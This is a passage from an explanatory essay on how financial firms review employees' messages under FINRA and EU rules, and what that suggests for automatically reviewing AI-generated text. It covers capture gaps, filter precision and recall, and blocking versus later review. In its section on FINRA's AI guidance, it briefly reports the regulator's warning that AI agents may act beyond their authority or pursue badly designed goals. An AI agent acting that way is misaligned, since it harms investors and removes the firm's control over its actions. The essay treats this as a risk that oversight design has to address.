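# What financial communications surveillance teaches about reviewing AI output automatically

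## How financial firms review their employees' messages

Communications surveillance is a firm's systematic review of its employees' business messages to find misconduct, errors and complaints. It is optional in most industries, but US brokerage firms have had to do it for decades, first with letters and later with faxes, emails, chats and texts. Their main regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes and enforces rules for them under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets.

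Firms have a duty to review messages because messages can carry or reveal several kinds of harm. A broker can promise a customer a return that can't be guaranteed. A customer can complain about a trade in an email that only the broker who made the trade will see. A banker who knows of a coming takeover can tip off a trader, who then commits insider trading by buying the target's shares before the news is out. Traders can also agree in a chat to manipulate the market by pushing up a price or spreading a false rumor. Trading records show what people bought and sold, but their messages are more likely to show why.

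### From every letter to a selection

Until 1998, US firms had to review all of their brokers' correspondence about securities transactions. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a predecessor of FINRA, each set a version of this rule for their members. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1997) describes both versions. The NYSE required firms to review outgoing letters before brokers sent them and incoming mail before brokers received it. The NASD required a supervisor to review and endorse every item in writing, but the supervisor could do this after the letter had gone out.

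Email made it hard to keep reviewing every message. In 1996 the SEC urged both bodies to adapt their rules to email, and it approved the amended rules on December 31, 1997. The most important deletion shown in NASD's *Notice to Members 98-11* (1998) is the word "all". Supervisors still had to review correspondence, but they could now use reasonable sampling. The amendment also extended the duty from messages about soliciting or executing trades to any messages relating to the firm's securities or investment banking business.

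A firm could let messages go out without reviewing all of them first, but only if it trained its staff in the review procedures, documented the training, and checked that staff followed the procedures. It also had to review some of every representative's correspondence with the public, and it could not exempt representatives or give them only a token review because they had long experience.

Incoming paper mail caused the most trouble. The SEC worried that brokers who opened their own mail could take checks from customers' letters or hide complaints about themselves, so NASD at first kept full review for paper. Fourteen letters of objection followed, mostly from the insurance industry, where many representatives worked in offices of one or two people with no supervisor there to open the mail. NASD's *Notice to Members 99-03* (1999) explains that the other changes took effect on April 7, 1998,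 but the paper mail requirement took effect on March 15, 1999, in a narrower form. Firms had to check incoming mail for complaints, money and securities, using a method that suited the office. If a firm could appoint someone to open the mail, that person could not work under the broker who received it.

The third step was guidance on how to do all this with electronic messages. The NASD and the NYSE jointly proposed it in June 2007, in NASD's *Notice to Members 07-30* (2007). They then merged their regulatory arms to form FINRA, which issued the final version that December as *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). The guidance covers written procedures, word lists, random samples, who reviews messages, how often, and how they record the reviews. Some firms had feared it would create a new duty to read every internal email, and FINRA answered that it would not. One commenter wanted firms to be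 free to leave out text messages, since surveillance systems generally could not capture them. FINRA replied that the duty depends on a message's content and audience, whatever its electronic form. A firm that could not capture a channel would have to keep its business off it.

### The rules in force

The current US rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, took effect on December 1, 2014. It requires a firm to review its correspondence with outsiders for customer complaints, instructions, money and securities, and any subject that other rules single out for review. One such subject is the content of research reports, over which investment bankers might pressure analysts. The firm must also review internal messages for the subjects that other rules single out. It decides how much more to review based on risk, and must record all of this in its written supervisory procedures, which state who reviews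 what, how and how often, and what happens next.

A registered principal, a supervisor who holds a FINRA registration for that role, is responsible for the reviews. Principals may delegate parts of the work but remain responsible for it. They may not supervise themselves or anyone who sets their pay or can end their employment, though there is a documented exception for very small firms and the most senior executives. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) accepts word-list screening as a means of review but holds the supervisor responsible for any deficiency in the system's criteria that makes its design unreasonable.

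FINRA judges a firm by whether its review system is "reasonably designed", a phrase that appears throughout Rule 3110. A firm breaches the rule if nobody could reasonably have expected its system to find bad emails, but one bad email getting through is not by itself a breach.

Article 16 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive requires investment firms to record phone calls and keep electronic messages about client orders and the firm's own dealing, even where no trade results. The text is reproduced in *Article 16 organisational requirements* by ESMA, the EU's markets authority. Firms must keep the records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and take all reasonable steps to stop staff doing such business on private devices that the firm cannot record. The duty to review the records is lighter, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation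 (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires only periodic monitoring in proportion to risk. Britain kept these duties after leaving the EU, and they are now in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, under *SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications*. Firms must monitor trading more closely than communications. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires ongoing monitoring of all orders and transactions for insider dealing and manipulation, using systems that produce alerts and "an appropriate level of human analysis". Firms must also keep their reasons for reporting or not reporting a suspicious trade for five years.

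When FINRA concludes that a US firm has failed to meet its obligations, the case often ends in a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent (AWC), a settlement in which the firm accepts a penalty and consents to FINRA's findings without admitting or denying them. Much of what is publicly known about failed reviews comes from these letters. They are detailed, and a firm has little reason to sign a plainly wrong account. But no hearing has tested the facts, and the letters mostly leave out the firm's side. They also cover only the failures that someone discovered.

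### One email through the system

Suppose a broker emails a retired customer that a new investment is guaranteed and that she cannot lose money on it, when in fact she can. The email violates FINRA's content standards, which prohibit false, exaggerated or promissory claims in any communication. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) restates these standards.

The firm's mail system delivers the message and puts a copy in an archive, where it must stay for at least three years. This step is called capture, and every later stage depends on it. If the broker had sent the same words from a personal phone, there would be no copy to review. Business messages sent through a channel that the firm does not record are called off-channel communications.

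Next, surveillance software compares the text with a lexicon, a list of words, phrases and search rules. "Guaranteed" is on the list, so the software raises an alert, which is a message or event flagged for a reviewer. A more careful broker might have written, "You'll sleep soundly with this one." No rule would match, and a person would see the email only if it fell into the random sample that many firms also draw.

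The alert goes into a queue. A reviewer reads the email and the messages around it, and judges whether something is wrong. Very often the message is harmless, which makes the alert a false positive. For example, the word "guarantee" also appears in the disclaimers at the bottom of ordinary business emails. This alert is real, but the reviewer probably lacks the authority to question the broker or compensate the customer. The reviewer therefore escalates the suspected problem, passing it to someone who can investigate and act. That person may pull the broker's other emails, call the customer, and discipline the broker.

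In the last stage, the firm records the review. Under Rule 3110, the record must include the reviewer's name, the message, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA also warns, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The standard of proof is much lower for messages that raise no alert. FINRA confirmed when it introduced the rule that the firm may rely on an electronic log showing that the software processed them, so a message recorded as reviewed may be one that no person read.

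All of this happens after the customer has received the email, so the firm can correct the harm and stop the next message but cannot recall the first one.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Three numbers measure how well such a system finds violations. At a hypothetical firm, employees send 1,000 messages in a day, ten of which are violations, and the software flags 50 messages.

| | Violations | Harmless messages | Total |
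|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are violations (10 in 1,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real violations (8 in 50, or 16%). Recall is the share of violations that the software flags (8 in 10, or 80%). The two violations it did not flag are misses.

Accuracy is not a useful measure of how well software finds violations. If 10 in every 1,000 messages contain a violation, software that flags nothing would be right about 990 of them and miss all 10 violations.

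Reviewers also miss violations. If the software flags eight of ten violating messages and a reviewer wrongly closes two of those alerts, the firm catches only six, so the recall of the whole process is 60%, even though the software's recall is 80%. A miss is therefore any violating message that the software did not flag or that a reviewer cleared.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which the designers of the software do not control. Write b for the base rate, r for recall, and f for the share of harmless messages that the software flags, which is 42 in 990 here, or about 4.2%. Then

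precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

When misconduct is rare, reviewers have to read many harmless messages to find each violation, even if the software is fairly good. Suppose the firm's employees behaved better, so that only one message in 1,000 was a violation, and the software stayed the same. Among 10,000 messages, there would be ten violations. The software would still flag eight of them, but it would also flag about 424 harmless messages, and precision would drop from 16% to just under 2%. A reviewer would read about 54 alerts for each violation found.

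Precision is also easier for a firm to measure than recall. Reviewers already work through the 50 alerts, so the firm can calculate precision from their judgments, to the extent that those are right. Recall depends on what is in the other 950 messages, and in an ordinary week nobody reads most of those.

### The same stages for AI-generated text

In AI output review, software, people or both check text produced by an AI system, before or after it reaches anyone. The text may be a chatbot's answers to customers, a summary of a medical file, computer code, or notes that AI agents write to each other during a long task. The stages are much the same as in a brokerage. Someone stores the text, then word filters, trained classifiers or reviewer models (AI models used to judge text from a person or another AI system) flag suspicious pieces. People read some of those and perhaps a random sample of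 the rest, and serious cases go to someone who can correct the output, change the system or switch it off.

AI output has to be reviewed automatically because there is too much of it for people to read. A person who spends one minute on each message can read 480 in an eight-hour day, so a service that produces a million answers a day would need more than 2,000 people reading all day. Most users also want their answer within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review it first. The NYSE's old rule that a supervisor read each letter before it was sent would be about as impractical for a chatbot as it was for email.

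Brokers' emails to a few customers have not required advance approval since 1998, but a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days still generally needs a principal's approval before the firm uses it. In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which of these messages need that approval, and took comments until September 11. Its reasons included changes in social media and the speed and volume of AI-generated text. Firms would remain responsible for their communications, whether a person or an AI system wrote them. A firm that does not review everything in advance would have to train staff, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up, which are nearly the same conditions as in the 1998 rule. These conditions fit AI imperfectly, because training an employee in the firm's procedures does not train the AI tool the employee runs.

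After the 2007 guidance came out, *Supervising Electronic Communications*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, called the financial industry an "extreme case" because monitoring there is compulsory, and suggested that companies in other fields could borrow from its methods. Those companies also wanted to monitor employees. The question here is how much of what brokers, banks and their regulators have learned about reviewing people's messages still holds when checking large volumes of text written by AI systems.

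## Setting the procedure: who is responsible and what is checked before release

Before a firm reviews any messages, it has to decide who is responsible for the review and which messages a supervisor must approve before they go out. Both decisions belong in its written supervisory procedures, and FINRA has penalized firms for leaving them out.

### Who is responsible

FINRA Rule 3110 makes the firm as a whole responsible for supervision, but the firm must also divide the work among particular people. It must assign a supervisor to every registered person, and its procedures must list the supervisors' titles, locations and responsibilities. The firm must also keep a record, for at least three years, of who held each supervisory post and when. An investigator who finds a bad email from two years ago can use that record to identify who was responsible for catching it.

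Assistants who do the reading for a supervisor need not be registered, but the supervisor must take reasonable steps to make sure they do it properly and keep evidence of those steps.

Besides the ban on supervising oneself, firms have a broader duty to keep conflicts of interest from weakening supervision. For example, a manager may go easy on a broker who brings in much of the firm's revenue, especially if the manager earns a share of it. A firm that relies on the exception to the ban must write down why the normal arrangement is impossible and how its substitute still meets the rule.

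FINRA (2026) found that the procedures of MCAP LLC, a New York brokerage, did not identify who should review its designated principals' messages, and that the firm let some of them review their own. This went on from at least October 2017 to May 2024, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $125k fine on MCAP*. As a result, the firm failed to reasonably review thousands of messages. In April 2026 MCAP accepted a censure and a $125,000 fine in a settlement that also covered several other failures.

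The same settlement describes a principal who had no supervisor while running MCAP's business of sponsoring stocks for over-the-counter trading. By May 2019, the firm knew that this principal was submitting forms to FINRA with a colleague's user ID and password, so that the colleague seemed responsible for more than 75 of them. MCAP did not assign the principal a supervisor until January 2023, and it missed at least 27 emails in which the principal misled companies about the status of their forms. FINRA does not say whether this principal was one of those who reviewed their own messages, so self-review may not be why MCAP missed the emails.

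Landolt Securities, an Illinois firm, had 36 registered representatives in 13 branch offices, according to Global Relay's *FINRA fines Landolt Securities for deficient supervision of electronic communications*. The firm reviewed emails, but its procedures did not state who should review them, how often, what to look for, or whether and how to escalate a suspicious message, as FX News Group's *FINRA fines Landolt Securities for deficient supervision of electronic communications* reports. No registered principal carried out or supervised the reviews. Landolt accepted a censure and a $25,000 fine. The reported findings all concern the procedures and how the firm carried them out, rather than any harmful email that got through.

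Procedures also have to cover the decisions delegates make. At Great Point Capital, a Chicago brokerage that settled with FINRA in the same month as MCAP, compliance associates reviewed alerts about possible market manipulation. The firm's procedures did not specify what the associates should evaluate or when they should escalate, and did not require a supervisor to check their decisions to close alerts. An associate could therefore end an inquiry without anyone more senior knowing.

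### When another company does the work

A firm that buys its review software or outsources the review is still responsible for the result. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) expects firms to have written procedures for supervising outsourced work. It also lists useful practices it has seen at firms, including finding out how a vendor uses generative AI, changing a tool's default settings to suit the firm's business and obligations, keeping an inventory of vendors' software and its versions, and assessing the subcontractors who handle the firm's data. FINRA adds that an outage at one vendor could affect many firms at once. Similarly, if many firms use the same review tool, they could all miss the same problems.

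AI products often involve a similar chain of companies. One company may run a customer chatbot on a second company's model and screen the answers with a third company's filter. If the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, each company can blame the other two. The brokerage approach would make the company that serves the customer responsible and require it to name a person accountable for the review. Naming someone would achieve little unless that person had the authority to tighten the filter or take the chatbot offline.

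What counts as self-review is less obvious in an AI system. One example is a model that judges output from the same kind of model. A more ordinary example is a product manager whose bonus depends on the chatbot's growth and who also decides how strict the filter is. That manager has much the same conflict of interest as a branch manager who depends on a star broker's commissions. The remedy in both cases is to give the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the outcome.

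MCAP's borrowed password is also relevant to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. If an agent works through an employee's login, the records will show the employee as the author of everything it sends. Giving the agent its own account, with only the access it needs, avoids this problem. FINRA already lists such access limits among its effective practices, for both "human and non-human accounts".

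### Which messages need approval first

Whether a brokerage message needs advance approval depends mainly on the type and number of recipients. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* divides written communications into three classes and defines a retail investor as anyone who is not an institutional investor.

| Class | Who receives it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A qualified principal approves it before first use, with some exceptions |
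| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | The firm reviews it under Rule 3110, based on risk, before or after sending |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors, such as other brokerages, government bodies and larger retirement plans | A principal reviews it under procedures the firm designs, before or after use |

The broker's email to one retired customer was correspondence. If the broker sent it to 26 customers in a month, it would become a retail communication, and a principal would have to approve it before it went out. The ban on false and promissory claims applies either way. Approving a message takes about as long for 30 readers as for 30,000, so it makes sense to spend a principal's time on the messages with the most readers.

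Some retail communications do not need advance approval, including posts in interactive online forums and material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. The firm reviews these as it reviews correspondence. FINRA's FAQ on the rule gives the example of material that only explains facts about individual retirement accounts.

Once a firm learns that an institutional client is forwarding its messages to retail investors, it must treat later messages to that client as retail communications until it reasonably concludes that the forwarding has stopped. The mere possibility that a client could forward a message does not make it a retail communication.

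Advance approval by a supervisor still lets many mistakes through. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a supervisor, called a principal, must approve each one before the firm files it. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 communications filed after first use and found that 10% broke the rules. The filed communications come from categories that FINRA chose, such as promotions for particular mutual funds, so the rate may be different for other retail communications.

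Firms filed another 4,501 communications before first use, and 24% of those failed. About four-fifths of the failures came from new firms, which must file widely distributed material in advance during their first year. Of their 1,295 filings, 889 failed. FINRA can also order an established firm that has departed from the rule's standards to file in advance.

An AI company could similarly start by offering a new system to a small group of users, have people check most answers before release, and relax the checks as evidence of good performance builds up. That evidence would apply only to the version tested, so a new model would need a new trial.

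### Chatbots and the three classes

In May 2024 FINRA added answers about AI to the same page. A chatbot's messages may fall into any of the three classes, depending on what kind of people receive them and how many. Its answer to one customer's question about her account is correspondence. If it serves only institutional investors, its answers are institutional communications. If it puts the same paragraph promoting a fund into chats with 26 retail customers within 30 days, that paragraph would seem to be a retail communication, which a principal should have approved in advance. If the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, the recommendation also comes under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which requires it to be in the customer's best interest.

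The count is harder when the chatbot words each answer differently. Twenty-six customers might read 26 different paragraphs that all promote the same fund, and FINRA's answer does not settle whether that is one communication or 26. The firm also can't be sure in advance whether a conversation about retirement accounts will turn into a recommendation. In July 2026 FINRA acknowledged that advance approval is hard to apply to AI-generated text, partly because how the text should be treated depends on how widely the firm distributes it and whether the text promotes something.

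FINRA's treatment of seminars suggests a partial solution. If a broker uses a sales script with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, the script is a retail communication and a principal must approve it. When a broker speaks without a script, the firm relies on training, surveillance and follow-up. A firm could combine the two methods for a chatbot. People would approve fixed passages on the riskiest subjects, such as fees and possible losses, and the chatbot would insert them unchanged. The firm would review the rest of each conversation afterwards.

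### Rule changes in 2026

If FINRA adopts the July 2026 proposal to let firms choose which retail communications need advance approval, the 25-recipient threshold will matter much less. Firms would instead weigh a non-exhaustive list of eight factors, including how complex the product is, who prepared the communication and how qualified they are, whether the communication makes a recommendation or includes performance data, how the firm distributes it, and whether earlier reviews found problems.

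The proposal would also let firms publish certain fund rankings before filing them with FINRA. Firms now have to file first and wait, which took an average of 17 business days in 2025. FINRA accepts that investors could act on misleading rankings before anyone corrects them. It considers the risk low because only about 13% of past filings in this category failed and its staff review filings made after publication in about 15 business days. This is not very reassuring, because a misleading ranking could stay in use for about three weeks, and FINRA does not estimate how many investors would act on it in that time.

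Two commenters on the proposal wanted FINRA to focus on the AI tools themselves. Gupta, a quantitative finance practitioner, argued in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that what matters is whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces the text. Arroyave, in *Jaime Arroyave Comment Regulatory Notice 26-14*, asked FINRA to state that AI should assist supervisors, not replace them, and that ambiguous or slang-heavy messages should go to a qualified person by default. Gupta's point is strong for chatbots, since nobody can approve millions of answers one by one, but a firm would still have to read some answers to know whether its control works.

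Rule 2210 has long banned most predictions of investment performance. FINRA (2026) proposed allowing projections and targeted returns under certain conditions, and *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reported in October that the SEC had approved the change. A filter that blocks every targeted return will be too strict under the new rule. Rule 3110 already requires firms to amend their procedures promptly when the rules change, and whoever runs an automated filter has to update it at the same time.

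### FINRA's advice on generative AI and agents

FINRA gives broader advice on AI in its annual oversight reports, which create no new legal requirements. The 2026 edition, published in December 2025, was the first with a section on generative AI. FINRA suggests that firms set up a formal process for business and technology experts to assess each proposed use, and that they test the model's accuracy, reliability and handling of private data. Once the tool is running, firms should monitor its prompts and outputs. This may include logging them, tracking the model version used, and having people regularly check for errors and bias.

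The report gives no figure for how accurate a tool should be or how many outputs people should read. Its wording is also mild for firms that rely on generative AI in their supervisory systems, whose procedures "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. Considering all three seems like the minimum for a tool that helps decide which messages a person reads.

The most common use FINRA found was summarizing documents and extracting information from them. Firms had begun mainly with internal work, where an employee can catch an error before it reaches a customer. Agents remove some of that protection. FINRA warned that they may act beyond their authority, take many steps that are hard to trace, or pursue badly designed goals in ways that hurt investors. It asked firms to consider where a person should have to approve an agent's work and how to restrict what the agent can do.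 FINRA's further post on agents in January 2026, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, also left the existing rules unchanged.

FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of member firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggestions about AI agents are more specific than before: narrow access to the firm's systems, no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes, detailed activity logs, and clear authority to shut the agent down.

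Limits on access reduce the need for review. If an agent cannot reach the payment system, it cannot make a bad payment, so nobody has to catch one in time. Someone also has to be assigned the authority to shut the agent down, including at night and on weekends if it runs then.

### Blocking first or reviewing later

For most AI-generated text, the practical choice is between having software block suspicious outputs before users see them and reviewing outputs afterward. Blocking denies some users a good answer, while reviewing afterward lets some harmful outputs reach users.

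Suppose a service produces one million harmless outputs a day and its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If the filter blocks everything it flags, those 5,000 outputs never reach the people who asked for them. If it only raises alerts, people get their outputs, but reviewers have 5,000 false alerts to read each day. At one minute each, that takes about 83 hours, which would require more than ten people working eight-hour days.

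Suppose the service also produces 100 harmful outputs a day, and the filter flags 80 of them. Blocking flagged outputs stops those 80 but also stops 5,000 good answers, or 62.5 for each harmful output stopped, and the other 20 harmful outputs still reach users. With review after release, all 100 reach users, and reviewers can find at most 80 of them in the alerts.

Whether blocking is worth that price depends on how bad the harm is. Let H be the part of the harm from one released violation that nobody can undo later, and C the cost of wrongly blocking one good answer. Leaving aside reviewers' time, blocking is better when

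80 × H > 5,000 × C, or H > 62.5 × C.

If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong delivery date, the shop can send a correction the next day, so H is small and blocking is probably not worth it. If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose, H is far more than 62.5 times C, the loss from a refused answer. The ratio of H to C needed to justify blocking also depends on how common violations are. With only ten harmful outputs a day, the same filter would stop eight of them and still block 5,000 good answers, so H would have to be more than 625 times C.

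Blocking an output automatically takes none of the reviewers' time, which makes it more appealing, but someone should still read a sample of the blocked outputs. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether it was justified, so complaints will reveal only some of the mistakes.

A service can also treat flagged outputs differently according to the filter's confidence. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 500 of the harmless outputs and 50 of the harmful ones. The service could block those 550 and release the other 4,530 flagged outputs with an alert. It would then block ten harmless outputs for each harmful one, but 30 harmful outputs would reach users before a reviewer read them.

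Holding a flagged output until a person has read it avoids blocking good answers, provided the reviewer judges correctly. It takes as much reading as review after release and keeps the recipient waiting. The delay is fine for a marketing email that can go out in the afternoon, but someone in a live chat will probably have left before the answer arrives.

Review after release helps the recipient only if the company can still reach them. A brokerage knows its customers and can call the woman who received the false guarantee. A public chatbot may have no way to contact an anonymous user, in which case a review can improve future answers but cannot correct the one already given. This is a reason for anonymous services to block more answers before release.

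The treatments in the table below are based on how many people an output reaches, how long its release can wait, and how reversible any harm would be. No regulator has prescribed them.

| AI output | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, help pages and mass emails | A person approves each one before release | One approval covers many readers, and the text can wait |
| Standard passages that a chatbot repeats | A person approves each passage once, and again after any change | The same error would reach every user who asks |
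| Ordinary chatbot answers | Release at once, with software flagging some for later review and people also reading a sample | Users need a quick answer, and most errors are minor or easy to correct |
| Answers that could cause serious, permanent harm, such as medicine doses | Software blocks suspicious answers before release, and people check a sample of the blocked ones | A later correction may come too late |
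| Summaries and drafts for employees | The employee checks the text before using it, and someone else reviews a sample | An employee can catch errors before they spread, but may grow careless |
| Payments, trades and account changes by agents | Deny the agent access, or require a person to approve each action | The action may be impossible to reverse |
| Any output from a new system or model version | Start with a small group of users and check most outputs before release | Nobody yet knows how often it fails |

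## Capturing every message that should be reviewed

If a message never gets into the review system, it can't be flagged by software or included in a sample. The firm's usual figures won't show the gap either, because a missing message raises no alert.

In the earlier example, the software flagged eight of ten violations and reviewers caught six. Suppose employees instead sent half their violations by text message from their own phones. The same software and reviewers would catch about three of the five that remain in email, and recall would fall from 60% to 30%. The firm might still capture 95% of all messages. Employees who know that the firm reads their email have a reason to send their worst messages another way, so the share of messages captured can be a poor guide to the share of violations captured.

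### How gaps arise

Many gaps are accidental. For example, a marketing team might start using a new mailing service that nobody connects to the archive, or a data feed might break over a weekend.

FX News Group's *FINRA fines H2C Securities* reports that H2C failed to preserve and review about 1.25 million messages on four platforms. It stopped using three of them in April 2021 and set up a feed from the fourth to its archive that July, but it could not recover most of the messages. The loss was less serious than it sounds, because most of the messages were mass marketing emails and H2C had kept at least one copy of many of them, though not the copy sent to each recipient. FINRA fined it $250,000. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Off-Channel Communications Are Not the Only Source of Electronic Recordkeeping Violations* cites the case as a reminder that firms can lose messages on systems they have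 approved, especially older ones.

In December 2021, technical problems stopped a vendor from archiving email for J.K. Financial Services, a small California firm. Archiving did not resume until July 2022. FINRA estimated that the firm failed to preserve or review 1,100 emails from 38 addresses. The firm's procedures did not identify who was responsible for archiving. Checking the archive for the previous week's email would have revealed the problem.

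Changing a mail server can break capture too. Many firms rely on journaling, in which the server sends a copy of each message to the archive. One firm changed servers without testing whether journaling would work on the new one, according to Mondaq's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Electronic Correspondence Failures*. FINRA also faulted the firm for not watching for irregularities in the volume of email entering its review platform. The firm discovered the failure in January 2019, reported it to FINRA and later paid a $150,000 fine.

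### Two large failures

TD Private Client Wealth, a brokerage owned by TD Bank, failed to review about 3.5 million emails from 691 employee accounts between February 2013 and June 2022. According to FINRA's public *BrokerCheck Report* on the firm, this happened because the firm often failed to add new employees' accounts to the queue from which it selected emails for review. Its written procedures did not explain how to add an account, or which department should do it and when. The departments involved misunderstood who was doing what.

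The firm occasionally checked the names in the queue by hand against a list of new hires. FINRA considered this unreasonable for a firm that hired about 860 people over the period. Compliance staff noticed missing accounts in November 2018 and again in August 2019, and asked the technology staff to add them. Apparently nobody confirmed that this had been done, and some of those accounts did not enter the queue until February 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Fines TD Private Client Wealth for Email Review Failures* (2023).

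FINRA fined the firm $600,000 in November 2023 and required a look-back review, a search of old messages for violations that the original review missed. The firm could choose which emails to search based on risk.

Between September 2016 and November 2022, Ally Invest Securities failed to preserve about 22.6 million communications with customers about trades, transfers of funds and other account activity, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits Ally Invest Securities With $850K Fine Over Emails* (2025). It also lost an unknown number of messages from about 90 mailboxes that were each shared by several employees. FINRA traced the losses to separate coding errors and other technical failures in three systems. In one case, the move to a new archive system deleted the feature that copied messages into the archive, as FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Deleting Electronic Communications Records*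 explains. Because of these losses, Ally could not go back and review much of the missing material, and it could not fully answer 39 inquiries from the SEC and FINRA.

Ally also failed to review at least 521,000 messages on time. Its procedures did not require staff to connect every group mailbox and customer-service account to the software that selected messages for review, and did not explain how to check the connections. FINRA had already warned the firm about a similar failure. It fined Ally $850,000 and credited the firm with reporting the problems before regulators found them.

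FINRA's summaries of the two cases describe no misconduct in the messages themselves. That may become useful evidence about TD once someone has searched the old emails, but it is very weak evidence about Ally's lost messages, since nobody can read them now.

### Business on personal phones

The largest enforcement campaign over missing messages concerned employees' use of their own phones. It began on December 17, 2021, when JPMorgan's securities firm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. The firm admitted that from at least January 2018 through November 2020 its employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it preserved none of these messages. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes the practice as firm-wide and not hidden. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the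 policy against it, did it too.

During that time, JPMorgan received subpoenas and document requests in numerous SEC investigations, and it often answered them without searching its employees' personal devices. Investigators got some evidence late and some not at all. On the same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and swaps, ordered JPMorgan to pay another $75 million (CFTC, 2021).

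The SEC then opened investigations at other firms and invited firms to come forward. The SEC (2026) counts 95 such actions between its 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, with $2.3 billion in penalties. That figure excludes the CFTC's penalties. Cybersecurity Law Report put the two agencies' combined total at nearly $3 billion by about spring 2024.

TD Private Client Wealth was among the firms. In August 2024, it and two affiliates agreed to pay a combined $30 million. The group allocated $1.8 million of this to TD Private Client Wealth, based on its share of the off-channel messages. This share of the penalty was three times what the firm had paid FINRA for leaving 3.5 million emails unreviewed. The SEC found that supervisors routinely used personal devices for business and that the three firms had failed to keep the substantial majority of the messages. It also found that missing records at one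 affiliate had likely affected other SEC investigations.

The SEC charged TD with failing to keep records and failing to supervise, but not with fraud. The regulator's entry in FINRA's database is marked "No" for whether the order rested on fraudulent, manipulative or deceptive conduct. The JPMorgan case was also about records and supervision.

### The argument over penalties

Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, two of the SEC's commissioners, had supported many of the early cases with reservations, but later objected to most of the penalties. In September 2024 they dissented in the Qatalyst Partners case, writing that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance", as ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024) reports. The SEC's enforcement director explained that Qatalyst paid no penalty, even though senior leaders had sent some of the messages, because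 it had reported itself, corrected the problem and taken substantial steps to comply. The commissioners wondered who could comply with the rule if a firm like that still broke it.

Sixteen firms that settled early asked the SEC to ease their settlements because firms caught later had received milder terms. The SEC refused in April 2025, with Peirce dissenting, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off-Channel Communications*.

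A year later, the SEC officially adopted the critics' view. In April 2026, under Chairman Paul Atkins, it said that the 95 cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and called them a misallocation of its resources. In March, Uyeda had told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritize standalone off-channel cases (Nicodemus, 2026). According to Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry*, Peirce called the campaign an example of what the agency should not be doing and thought the record-keeping rules should be reviewed in light of new technology. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists possible changes to those rules among the SEC's plans.

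The duty to keep the messages remains. Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026) reports that a judge allowed one contested off-channel charge to go forward. *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era* (Wingfield, 2026) warns brokers not to read the SEC's change of course as a change in what regulators care about.

FINRA was still bringing such cases in 2026. In February, Velocity Capital, a New York brokerage, accepted a $125,000 fine for off-channel messages and several unrelated failures. Its procedures limited business messages to the firm's own systems, but FINRA found the firm never checked whether employees complied. Supervisors knew at least seven people, including principals, were using other channels. Employees had copied supervisors on business emails sent from personal addresses. The firm failed to review or keep hundreds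 of messages.

Regulators defend the penalties by arguing that off-channel messages are often impossible to recover and that their loss can impede investigations, as Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* explains. This weakens the argument from lack of harm, because the missing messages would have contained some of the evidence of harm. It doesn't show that there was much harm to find, or that $2.3 billion was the right penalty for the missing messages. The critics' argument about feasibility seems stronger. No firm can record everything its employees type on phones they own, so a standard of perfect capture would punish careful and careless firms alike. Velocity, where supervisors received the evidence in their own inboxes and did little about it, would fail a much more lenient standard.

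### Comparing counts

A firm can find many technical gaps by comparing how many messages the mail server handled with how many reached the archive. It needs to do this for each account and each day, because a total can hide a serious gap.

In this invented example, a brokerage has 200 email accounts. Each cell gives the server's count followed by the archive's count.

| Account | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
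|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established broker | 112 / 112 | 98 / 98 | 105 / 105 | 120 / 120 | 101 / 101 |
| New broker | 44 / 0 | 39 / 0 | 51 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 42 / 0 |
| Complaints mailbox | 61 / 61 | 58 / 58 | 64 / 64 | 60 / 0 | 63 / 0 |
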